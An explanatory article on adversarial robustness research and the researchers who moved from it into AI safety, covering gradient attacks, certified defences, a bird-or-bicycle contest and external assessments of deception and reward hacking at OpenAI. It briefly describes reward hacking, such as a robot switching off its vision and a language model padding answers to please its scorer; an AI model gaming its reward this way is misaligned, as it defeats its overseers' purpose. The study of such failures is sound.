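# Researchers who moved from adversarial robustness into AI safety and alignment

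## What adversarial robustness and AI safety are

Adversarial robustness is the study of how machine learning models behave when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make them fail. The term also refers to how well a model keeps behaving correctly on such inputs, which the field tries to measure and improve. AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of control. From about 2016, a small number of robustness researchers turned to AI safety, and some of them went on to lead safety teams or found safety organisations.

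### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term in a study of image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "car" or "dog" to a picture. For every network and every picture they tried, a computer search found an almost identical picture that the network mislabelled. Random noise did far less damage. When noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely readable to a person, 51% of the answers were still correct. Changes found by search had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and left none correct.

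A simple classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose its inputs are the 10,000 brightness values of a 100-by-100 picture, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. On ordinary pictures the positive and negative terms largely cancel, and one picture of a cat gets a total of +4.

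An attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 10, from +4 to −6, and the label changes from cat to dog. In an ordinary digital picture, with 256 levels of brightness, no pixel changes by more than about two and a half levels. If the attacker instead chose at random whether to darken or brighten each pixel, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.1.

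The arithmetic comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If ε is the largest change allowed to any one input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs, the worst-case shift is ε × m × n. It grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes more. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep neural networks, which stack many layers of such sums, behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. This has not held up well as a full account of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more sharply along the attacker's direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. The example still helps explain why many tiny changes can add up.

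### Attacks, and training against them

In a deep network nobody can read the worst direction off the weights. Attackers use the gradient instead. They start from the network's loss, which Carlini (2018), in *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning*, defined as a measure of how wrong the network is on an input for a given label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture lists, pixel by pixel, how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same small amount:

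change to the input = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient; ε is again the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It takes little computation because it uses the same calculation as training. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, although people can still read the altered digits.

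A stronger version takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each and pulls the picture back whenever it strays outside the permitted range. Researchers know it as projected gradient descent. It became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

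In the formula, δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than ε. "Max over δ in S" means taking the permitted change that does the most harm. E is the average over inputs x and their labels y, drawn from the kind of data the model will be used on. "Min over θ" means finding the parameters that make this average of worst cases as small as possible. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum.

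Adversarial training puts the formula into practice by repeatedly attacking the current network and adjusting its parameters to do better on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. No practical attack is sure to find the true inner maximum, so a network may learn to resist the attacks it saw in training and still fail against a stronger one.

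### Threat models and certified defences

A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker who may change a picture without limit can turn it into a picture of something else. They followed an old rule of cryptography in assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They also asked for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested.

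A thought experiment in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) shows the reason for that demand. Suppose a network reports only its final label and hides its probabilities. A tiny change to the picture usually doesn't change the label, so a gradient attack has no gradient to follow. Yet every picture that fooled the network before still fools it. The attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and use the results against the original, often successfully. Most defences published in that period failed once someone tried hard enough to break them.

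A certified defence tries to prove mathematically that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the output. The proof is simple for the linear cat classifier. The sizes of its weights add up to 1,000, so changing each pixel by at most ε moves the score by at most 1,000 × ε, and a score of +4 stays positive for any ε below 0.004. For deep networks, an exact calculation like this takes too much computation. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, instead computed an upper bound on how much an attack could change the score of a small network with one hidden layer, and trained the network to keep that bound low. Their network misread 4.2% of unaltered handwritten digits, and the proof guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error rate above 35%.

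The guarantee covers only changes within the stated limit, which is a crude proxy for whether a person would notice the change. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes changes that are large by the mathematical measure but hard to notice. These changes made certified classifiers give a wrong label with a confident certificate.

### What safety researchers worried about around 2016

Alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, began largely as a worry about machines far more capable than people. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California had worked on that prospect for years, mostly without reference to the machine learning systems of the day. Many AI researchers avoided the subject. In the *Transcript* of an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit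 concerned with risks from advanced technology, Conn (2016) recalled that speaker after speaker at that summer's White House symposia on AI insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They argued that accidents could be studied without invoking superintelligence. Their running example was an office cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because doing so is faster, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. It cannot ask people about every object it is about to throw away, so it has to learn from sparse supervision. Behaviour that worked in a factory could do harm in an office. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision.

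That last failure is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. Amodei and colleagues connected it with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. A hypothetical robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies, on the assumption that clean offices use more of them, could pour bleach down the drain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking a practical daily issue and gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because the model scoring its answers has learned to associate length with quality.

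Another worry was what a system would infer from limited examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a classifier trained to recognise cats from pictures of house cats and dogs. Those pictures don't establish whether a wild cat counts as a cat, so the classifier may label one differently from how a person would.

### Why the subjects looked related

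Adversarial robustness and AI safety both deal with a gap between the rule a designer had in mind and the rule a model learned. In both, a search finds the gap, which ordinary testing can easily miss. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a system that fails one time in a billion would pass a million random tests more than 99.9% of the time, whereas an attacker looking for failures can find one almost directly. Training a system to get high reward is also a search. If the reward comes from a learned model, the search may end at inputs on which that model is badly wrong, much as an attacker's search for high loss ends at a picture of a cat that a classifier labels "dog". Amodei and colleagues described adversarial examples as one form of reward hacking and adversarial training as a partial remedy. Eight months later, OpenAI recommended adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that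 researchers could work on in the short term.

It is less clear how similar the two problems are. An adversarial example usually involves an outsider who wants the model to fail, while much of alignment concerns what a system does when nobody is attacking it. Amodei and colleagues listed security as a separate, related topic. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI later made the most direct argument for a practical link in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay argues that most plans for aligning a powerful system rely on helper models to train or check it, and that a helper that fails under adversarial pressure will also fail against the system it is supposed to supervise. It also reports that safety researchers had often assumed models would become robust on their own as they improved.

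In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined the set of all images that a standard network confidently places in one class. That set extended in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of the class vary in only 10 to 20. Almost any picture is therefore close to an image the network would confidently classify as a cat. They describe this as misalignment at the level of perception and as a warm-up problem for alignment proper. Their measurements make the gap between human and machine concepts hard to dispute, but applying them to a system's goals still relies on analogy.

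### What counts as a move

Because the two fields overlap so much, whether a researcher changed fields depends on the definition used. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness as one of four safety problems, alongside alignment, monitoring models and reducing hazards in deployment. By that definition, someone who had spent a decade on the robustness of image classifiers was working on AI safety all along. Under the 2016 division, much of the same work was AI security, the protection of AI systems and their users from attackers. It is more informative to ask separately whether a person's research topic, stated aim and job changed.

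A researcher's topic and motivation often don't change together. One researcher can move gradient attacks from image classifiers to chatbots and still consider the work computer security, while another can continue the same experiments but begin to justify them by the dangers of advanced AI. A change of employer doesn't show whether either has changed. For example, the title of Nicholas Carlini's 2025 post "Career Update: Google DeepMind → Anthropic", as listed in the *'adversarial examples (AI)' directory* on gwern.net, records only a change of job.

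The order in which researchers entered the two fields also matters. Some took up robustness because they already worried about advanced AI. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and the paper on the certified defence for handwritten digits two years later. Others worked on robustness first and came to safety afterwards, and only their careers can show whether robustness work led people to safety.

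Researchers' aims are much harder to establish than the dates of their papers and jobs. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues gave three common reasons for studying defences: to stop real attackers, to test how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress towards human abilities. They did not list risk from advanced AI, but nine people signed the paper, and a list they could all accept is weak evidence of what any one of them believed. Given the mood Conn described, some researchers may also have kept long-term worries out of print. A published statement of concern therefore shows that the worry had begun by that date, but researchers who published none may still have been worried.

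## The first crossings at Google Brain, 2016 to 2018

Google Brain, an AI research group inside Google, and OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, were early meeting places for robustness and safety researchers, and several people worked at both. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah sat side by side at Brain for a time and wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while at Google. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders of the AI company Anthropic, one founder recalled talking to 20 Brain researchers to build support for publishing the paper.

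Brain also had an adversarial machine learning team led by Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper that introduced adversarial examples. In *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed one of its engineers, Catherine Olsson. She said that few people at Brain called their work AI safety, but that the robustness work counted if the term meant getting assurance that a system would behave as its designers wanted. She thought it very unlikely that anyone would attack a real product by slightly altering every pixel, but considered this a valuable "toy problem" for sharpening ideas.

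In September 2018 Goodfellow and Olsson proposed a contest for a harder problem. They made the proposal with three Brain colleagues, Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini and Chiyuan Zhang, and with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI.

### A contest with no limit on the attacker

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) wanted a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, even when an attacker can show it any picture. Most earlier work had let the attacker make only small changes to a given picture. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) had dropped that limit four months earlier in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, using a network that produces pictures from scratch. Brown and Carlini's team planned a contest that would accept pictures from any source. Brown and Olsson (2018) suggested photographs, 3D renderings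 and composites in the announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*.

The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people do easily. Under the proposed rules, a defender would submit a classifier that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To qualify, it had to correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so a defender could not win with a program that always abstained. The classifier could abstain on any number of pictures outside that set.

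Attackers then receive everything, including the program, its training code and its weights. At least three human judges examine each submitted picture, and all of them must be certain that it shows a bird and no bicycle, or the reverse. The object must be real, whole and unobstructed, and must fill at least half the picture. For example, an attacker might submit a photograph of a heron in front of a wire fence. If the judges all see a bird, the defence loses if the classifier answers "bicycle" and survives if it answers "bird" or abstains.

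One confident mistake was enough to break a defence. A review board would choose promising entries and offer a small prize for breaking each one. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days after that would win half of the total prize pool. The organisers had not yet decided how large the pool would be.

These rules changed what counted as success. The usual score was an average over test pictures. Here a defence f had to satisfy a condition on every picture x to which all the judges gave the label y:

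f(x) = y or f(x) = abstain

Brown and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car whose vision system reports with high confidence that nobody is in front of it. Good average performance gives little assurance in that situation, but a system that can detect its own uncertainty can slow down or ask for help. Abstaining is useful only when the system has a safe alternative.

Dropping the limit on changes also made attacks harder to score. A slightly altered picture of a bird is still a picture of a bird, so under the old rules a computer could score thousands of attacks without human help. With arbitrary pictures, a person has to check what each one shows.

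Brown and colleagues also calculated how small a share of possible pictures the old rules covered. If a picture has 229 by 229 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, an attacker who can move each pixel by up to 16 levels can reach about 32 of the 256 values, or one eighth, for each of the 52,441 pixels. The pictures within reach of all 40,152 pictures in a standard test set then make up less than one in 10^47,000 of the possible pictures. (The paper gives one in 10^4,494, an arithmetic slip that does not affect the point.) This is weaker evidence against the old rules than it looks, because nearly all the other pictures are noise that no judge would call a bird or a bicycle.

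### What became of the contest

The organisers planned a warm-up in which defenders faced three fixed attacks. The first estimated the gradient from changes in the classifier's probabilities, the second moved along the boundary between the two answers, and the third tried many rotations and shifts of each picture. Brown and colleagues warned that a worthless defence could pass much of this test, and built one in a few lines of code. It added random noise to the picture, which kept moving the boundary, and rounded the probabilities to 0 or 1, which hid the gradient. This stopped the first two attacks without making the classifier any better at recognising birds, but the third still worked because it tries every option.

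The leaderboard on the project's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, shows that scores rose quickly. Each score is the classifier's accuracy after it has abstained on a fifth of the images. An ordinary network from Google Brain scored 1.6% against the gradient-estimating attack and 4% against the boundary attack. In January 2019 an entry by Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li scored 100% and 95% against the same attacks. That December, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, submitted an entry that scored 100% against every attack, one of which Uesato had helped devise.

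In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, but it seems never to have opened. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to the project's code to 17 September 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* page still showed that date more than five years later. Nobody was paid to design new attacks against the winning entry, so its perfect score is weak evidence on the question the contest was meant to settle.

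### The argument about real attackers

Two months before the contest paper, Goodfellow had co-authored a broader criticism of his own field's research practices, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). The paper examined the threat model behind well over fifty papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Many of them presented their defences as improving security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to work under these restrictions and could not find a compelling one.

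The attackers they did find had much more freedom. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer writes each message from scratch and only needs to get the advertisement through. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign altered so that self-driving cars would misread it, but a vandal could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

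Gilmer and colleagues also proposed a simple check called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a defence against tiny changes raises a network's error rate from one picture in 20 to one in 10, an attacker who may use any picture needs about 10 tries on average instead of 20. Many published defences raised the error rate on ordinary inputs, which made the models more vulnerable to this attack.

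An experiment on handwritten digits showed how narrow the protection could be. Mądry's group had trained the best available network against small changes. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background beyond a margin around each digit, and the network got every picture wrong. They also drew a single line across each picture at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network. Half the time, this produced an error within six tries.

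Goodfellow disagreed with part of the argument, and the paper prints this dissent. His co-authors held that a classifier with more errors overall should be easier to attack. He replied that it matters more how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it. The fast gradient sign method picks out a single point near each picture. Such points take up no volume at all, yet on most undefended networks they reliably contain mistakes. He proposed choosing a defence by how often one expects an attacker. If p is the share of inputs that come from an attacker, a defence is worth having when

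p × (errors prevented under attack) > (1 − p) × (errors added otherwise)

with both quantities measured as rates. For one defence that Goodfellow had helped design, the break-even point was 7.1%. The sum is only as good as its threat model, however, since it assumes that attackers keep to small changes.

Another reply gave up the claim about security and defended the research on other grounds. Goodfellow noted that work on small changes could be useful basic research. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, Olsson, writing online as catherio (2019), called adversarial examples "a proof of concept". She argued that they prove a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making obvious mistakes, whether or not anyone would attack it that way. When she introduced the essay to alignment researchers in a forum post of the same title, a commenter doubted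 that the field saw its work like this. Many papers introduced new kinds of adversarial example without giving any such reason, perhaps because researchers thought that reviewers wanted a practical threat. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, another forum post, gives a simpler explanation for the research, which is that the problem fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of any particular application.

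Later work mostly supports the critics on security. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Ivan Evtimov, Cui and colleagues drew on their evaluation of a widely deployed product to argue for looking at whole systems instead of isolated networks. Evtimov had been the first author of the best-known stop-sign attack. In a 2021 talk, *Attacks That Matter*, Carlini urged colleagues to attack real systems under realistic threat models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) is more mixed. Its survey of 271 practitioners found that the threat models behind six much-studied kinds of attack all applied somewhere in industry, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information they would rarely have in practice.

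The bird-or-bicycle contest addressed only half of this criticism. It did not limit attackers to small changes, but it protected no real product, and an attacker would gain nothing by getting a bird classified as a bicycle. The contest makes more sense as a test of whether anyone could build a system that never fails badly, which is closer to a safety researcher's concern than to a security engineer's.

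### Where the authors came from and went

Christiano did not reach alignment through robustness. In 2017, the year before the contest paper, he was the first author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In it, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one, and the system learned its goal from those choices. A one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write down as a formula, from a few hundred comparisons. By 2018 he was working on ways to break a hard question into smaller ones so that people could supervise systems whose work they could not check directly.

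In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In late 2022 he and one of Anthropic's founders began to discuss what became the responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter safety measures to tests of what a model can do. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute.

Brown co-authored the human preferences paper, and his interest in safety probably went back further. In the founders' conversation, a speaker the transcript does not name recalls telling advisers in 2016, "I wanna help out with AI safety, but I'm not great at math." Some advisers said the work required decision theory, but OpenAI said it needed engineers. The speaker also mentions a past in startups, and the description fits Brown. Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025) introduces him as a self-taught engineer and former startup founder who once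 got a B-minus in linear algebra.

After leaving Google Brain, Brown returned to OpenAI, helped build the language model GPT-3 and then co-founded Anthropic. Zero G Talent's *Tom Brown*, a profile drawn from the records of the startup investor Y Combinator, lists him in 2026 as Anthropic's chief compute officer, a job that involves supplying computing power. Safety is a stated purpose of the company, but Brown had moved away from robustness research.

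Olsson's route was less direct. She left a doctorate in computational neuroscience in 2016 and wrote to an acquaintance at OpenAI. She told Wiblin and Harris that machine learning had looked like a good career and that she had friends who worried about its long-term effects. After she joined OpenAI, she was struck by how few people there were thinking seriously about the long term, and she began to steer her own career towards it before she joined Goodfellow's team.

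By July 2020, Olsson was working on risks from advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, according to *Catherine Olsson ’08*, a profile in her old school's magazine (Collins, 2020). There she used her knowledge of robustness to help direct grants. She was one of two investigators of a grant for Aleksander Mądry's research at MIT, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $1.43 million "as a means to improve AI safety". She also investigated a $330,792 grant, which Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Adversarial Robustness Research* describes in the same words. The contest's code ended up in Open Philanthropy's GitHub account. LLMpeople's *Catherine Olsson*, a directory entry last reviewed in March 2026, links her to Anthropic and to work on alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but does not give a current job title.

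Alignment has not been the centre of Goodfellow's career. In an interview for Mila's *Spotlight on our Alumni*, he said he had directed machine learning in Apple's Special Projects Group from 2019 to 2022. He then joined DeepMind out of concern about climate change, after its researchers had used machine learning to control a fusion reactor. He worked on fusion power and, to a lesser extent, on the factual accuracy of language models, which has some bearing on safety. In October 2025 he still described himself as a research scientist at DeepMind and was posting about its fusion work.

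These histories give little reason to think that writing the paper together turned anyone towards safety. Christiano, Brown and Olsson were all interested in safety beforehand and moved from it into robustness. Brown's and Olsson's accounts of their motives come from interviews and may be tidier than the events, but the 2017 paper is independent evidence of Brown's and Christiano's earlier interest. OpenAI is more likely than the contest to have influenced Olsson, since her concern grew while she worked there. The co-authors who came to the project as robustness researchers are a better test. Goodfellow, the most prominent of them, left for other subjects within a year, and Carlini did not join Anthropic until 2025, too late for any effect of a single collaboration to be easy to detect.

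## Berkeley researchers who chose robustness because of AI risk, from 2016

Jacob Steinhardt, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave were also interested in safety when they started working on robustness, but they continued to work on robustness for years. Steinhardt joined the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019, and Hendrycks and Gleave earned their doctorates there. Each later founded or co-founded a nonprofit: Transluce for Steinhardt, the Center for AI Safety for Hendrycks and FAR.AI for Gleave.

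### Steinhardt's reasons

Steinhardt began his degree at MIT intending to become a professor of mathematics. He recalled in a June 2021 podcast interview, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, that in 2011 he thought anything smarter than humans would be "a super big deal". He had read both that it could be very dangerous and that it could be one of the best technologies ever. He did not know which to believe, and chose graduate school in machine learning partly to find out.

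Records from before his robustness papers support this account. In 2012 he helped found a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers with Paul Christiano and three others. Kumar's *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (2016) lists an $88,050 safety grant for the programme, which was to present AI safety research as a career. By August 2015 Steinhardt was also a science adviser to Open Philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), he discussed which security problems might take decades to solve and matter only once AI was far more capable.

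The best evidence is an essay Steinhardt published that June as a doctoral student at Stanford, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. Much of it concerns ordinary engineering problems, such as a program for identifying names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% to 58% on a dataset that looked much the same. But Steinhardt also argued that highly capable AI could cause a global catastrophe, and that its values would be harder to get right than its knowledge. If a system wrongly predicts that a bridge will hold, the bridge's collapse reveals the error, but there may never be a similar event that corrects wrong values.

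Six years later he gave Imbue the same argument as a reason for working on robustness. A system may learn well what people want in the situations where they show it. In new situations it can keep checking its beliefs against the world, but it may get little further feedback on what people want, especially if it is smarter than they are or acts too fast for them to follow. The 2015 essay proposed five lines of research, including formal verification, but did not mention adversarial examples, so his concern about advanced AI came before his choice to work on adversarial robustness.

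### Errors without an answer key

A year after the essay, Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Olah announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* as an attempt to ground a "very hypothetical and speculative" discussion in real machine learning research. Steinhardt was then working with his supervisor, Percy Liang, on one of the problems the paper raised: how to tell that a model is failing in unfamiliar conditions without the correct answers.

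A simplified version of their approach uses three classifiers that answer the same yes-or-no questions. Suppose that they make mistakes independently of one another and that each is equally likely to err whether the right answer is yes or no. Let cᵢ be twice the accuracy of classifier i, minus 1, and let Aᵢⱼ be how often classifiers i and j agree. Then 2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = cᵢ × cⱼ, and so

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

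If the pairs of classifiers agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, c₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Provided the first classifier does better than chance, c₁ is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answer to any question, but it does require the classifiers' errors to be independent. An attacker who can fool all three classifiers at once breaks that assumption.

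### Adversaries in the data and in the input

Steinhardt spent the last two years of his doctorate studying adversaries who corrupt training data and adversaries who alter the inputs to a trained model. His work on training data grew out of a question about how a system could learn human values. Such a system would need information from many people, some of whom would make mistakes or lie, so he wanted something like an error-correcting code for their answers. He and his colleagues then found that the same mathematics applied to any corrupted training data.

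An average gives no protection, since one extreme enough false entry can move it anywhere. The median resists this when each entry is a single number. But if every entry has d numbers, an attacker can shift each of the d medians a little, and the total error grows roughly as the square root of d. Modern models may have millions of dimensions. Several groups, including Steinhardt's, found methods that avoid most of this growth.

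Steinhardt's own most surprising result concerned learning from data that is mostly false. If two thirds of the entries may be fake, an attacker can build two fake datasets as large and coherent as the real one, and no method can identify the real one. A learning algorithm can still produce three models, one of which is right. Steinhardt told Imbue that the result's practical significance was unclear.

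His work on altered inputs included the certified defence for handwritten digits that he wrote with Aditi Raghunathan and Liang. It gave him one case in which a formal guarantee was possible. In 2015 he had observed that nobody knew how to state formally that a speech transcript is accurate. By contrast, a computer can check the statement that no change of at most 0.1 to each pixel alters the label. Let f be the amount by which a wrong label's score exceeds the right one's. Then

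f(x + δ) − f(x) ≤ ε × max ‖∇f‖₁

where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the entries in the gradient, and the maximum is over every picture within the limit ε. Unlike the weights of a linear classifier, the gradient of a network with a hidden layer changes as hidden units switch on and off, and m units have 2ᵐ on-off patterns, far too many to check. The three researchers replaced that search with a semidefinite programme, an easier optimisation problem whose answer may be too high but is never too low. In a second paper that year, they computed a separate bound for each picture and extended the method to deeper networks.

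Steinhardt credits these two years with most of what got him an academic job. Before he started at Berkeley, he spent four months at Open Philanthropy and six at OpenAI, where he became convinced that researchers can learn things from large experiments that they can't learn from small ones. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, surprised him. He had gone into robustness partly because models did badly on unfamiliar data, and training on much more data seemed to have solved much of that problem.

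By 2021 his main interest was measurement. He compared it with climate science, where decades of temperature records let people recognise heatwaves as part of a trend. He wanted similar records for AI, especially of sudden jumps in ability and of deception. One idea was to ask people what they thought of a recommended article after one second, 30 seconds and a week, to see whether a system had learned to please them only briefly.

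### Transluce and the assessment at OpenAI

In October 2024 Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds open tools for examining AI systems. In their founding letter, they argued that companies, because of their commercial interests, cannot be the main judges of their own models' safety. Transluce's tools use AI agents to search for particular behaviours and to explain a model's internal activity. The founders hoped to let users search for cases where deception-related features are active inside a model but do not show in its output. Like adversarial attacks, this work searches for failures, but it no longer aims to produce a wrong label.

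A reader of the letter objected that developers would train their models to do well on any public test, and suggested offering evaluation as a service so that the tester would know how many attempts a company had made. Transluce has since adopted a form of private testing. On 13 November 2026, it announced in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it had agreed to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December, to judge how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Three days later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce as one of four assessors, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR.

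Transluce's assessors will see some models' unedited reasoning, many records of past tests and at least one internal-only OpenAI model. OpenAI pays for computing but not for their work. It also approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

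NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but Transluce itself wrote that the pilot does not offer this. Transluce will publicly report the requests OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge how much the limits mattered. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists Steinhardt as Transluce's chief executive and an associate professor at Berkeley.

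### Hendrycks and his benchmarks

Hendrycks says he had decided to work on safety before he published anything. In The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he said he wanted to write one ordinary paper to learn how research is done "before I get into the safety stuff". In the first week of an internship in 2016, he came up with the GELU, a smooth function that a network applies to the output of each unit. Most leading language models came to use it or a close variant. He says he has worked only on safety since.

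Later in 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel studied out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising when an input is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a lorry as one or the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether an unusually low probability for the network's top answer was a sign that the input may be unfamiliar. They measured the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher probability than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. The method worked better than chance but left much room for improvement. SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks* still describes it as the field's main baseline, the result that new methods have to beat.

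He took the same approach with ImageNet-C, which he published with Thomas Dietterich in 2019. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-C contains its 50,000 validation pictures after 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow, noise and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Researchers may not train on these kinds of damage. For each kind, a network's score is

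corruption error = (sum of its error rates at the five levels) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The baseline is AlexNet, a network from 2012. If a new network has an average error rate of 45% in snow and AlexNet has one of 75%, the new network's score for snow is 45/75, or 60%. The final result is the mean of the scores for all 15 kinds.

ImageNet-C measures how well a model copes with conditions its designers did not prepare it for. It does not measure adversarial robustness, because its disturbances, such as snow, are not chosen to fool a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that newer networks made fewer mistakes on damaged pictures, but mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all pictures. The number of additional mistakes caused by the damage had barely changed since AlexNet. They also found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already broken still protected against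 milder disturbances.

*Natural Adversarial Examples*, which Hendrycks wrote that year with Steinhardt, Dawn Song and two others, came closer to testing the worst case, using unaltered pictures. The team collected ordinary photographs and kept only those that ResNet-50, a standard network, got wrong, which left the 7,500 pictures that form ImageNet-A. In one of them, a network labelled a squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. This selection guaranteed that ResNet-50 would fail, but another network that had played no part in it got only about 2% right. Different networks evidently rely on many of the same misleading cues. The low score is little guide to how often such pictures turn up in practice.

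In 2020 Hendrycks, Steinhardt and others released MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while smaller models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. MMLU measures knowledge and problem-solving and has little to do with robustness. It serves Steinhardt's aim of tracking abilities as they grow, but it also gave companies a target to train towards, and leading models now score so well that it hardly distinguishes between them. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper that Hendrycks co-wrote, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability, so a developer could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

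Steinhardt told Imbue that most of the credit for these datasets belonged to Hendrycks, who had been building them before Steinhardt came to Berkeley. He also said that building benchmarks is risky because the builder is "hostage to a community" and has to hope that other researchers find the benchmark interesting enough to compete on. If they do, the builder has in effect chosen a problem for hundreds of other researchers to work on.

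### Recruiting a field

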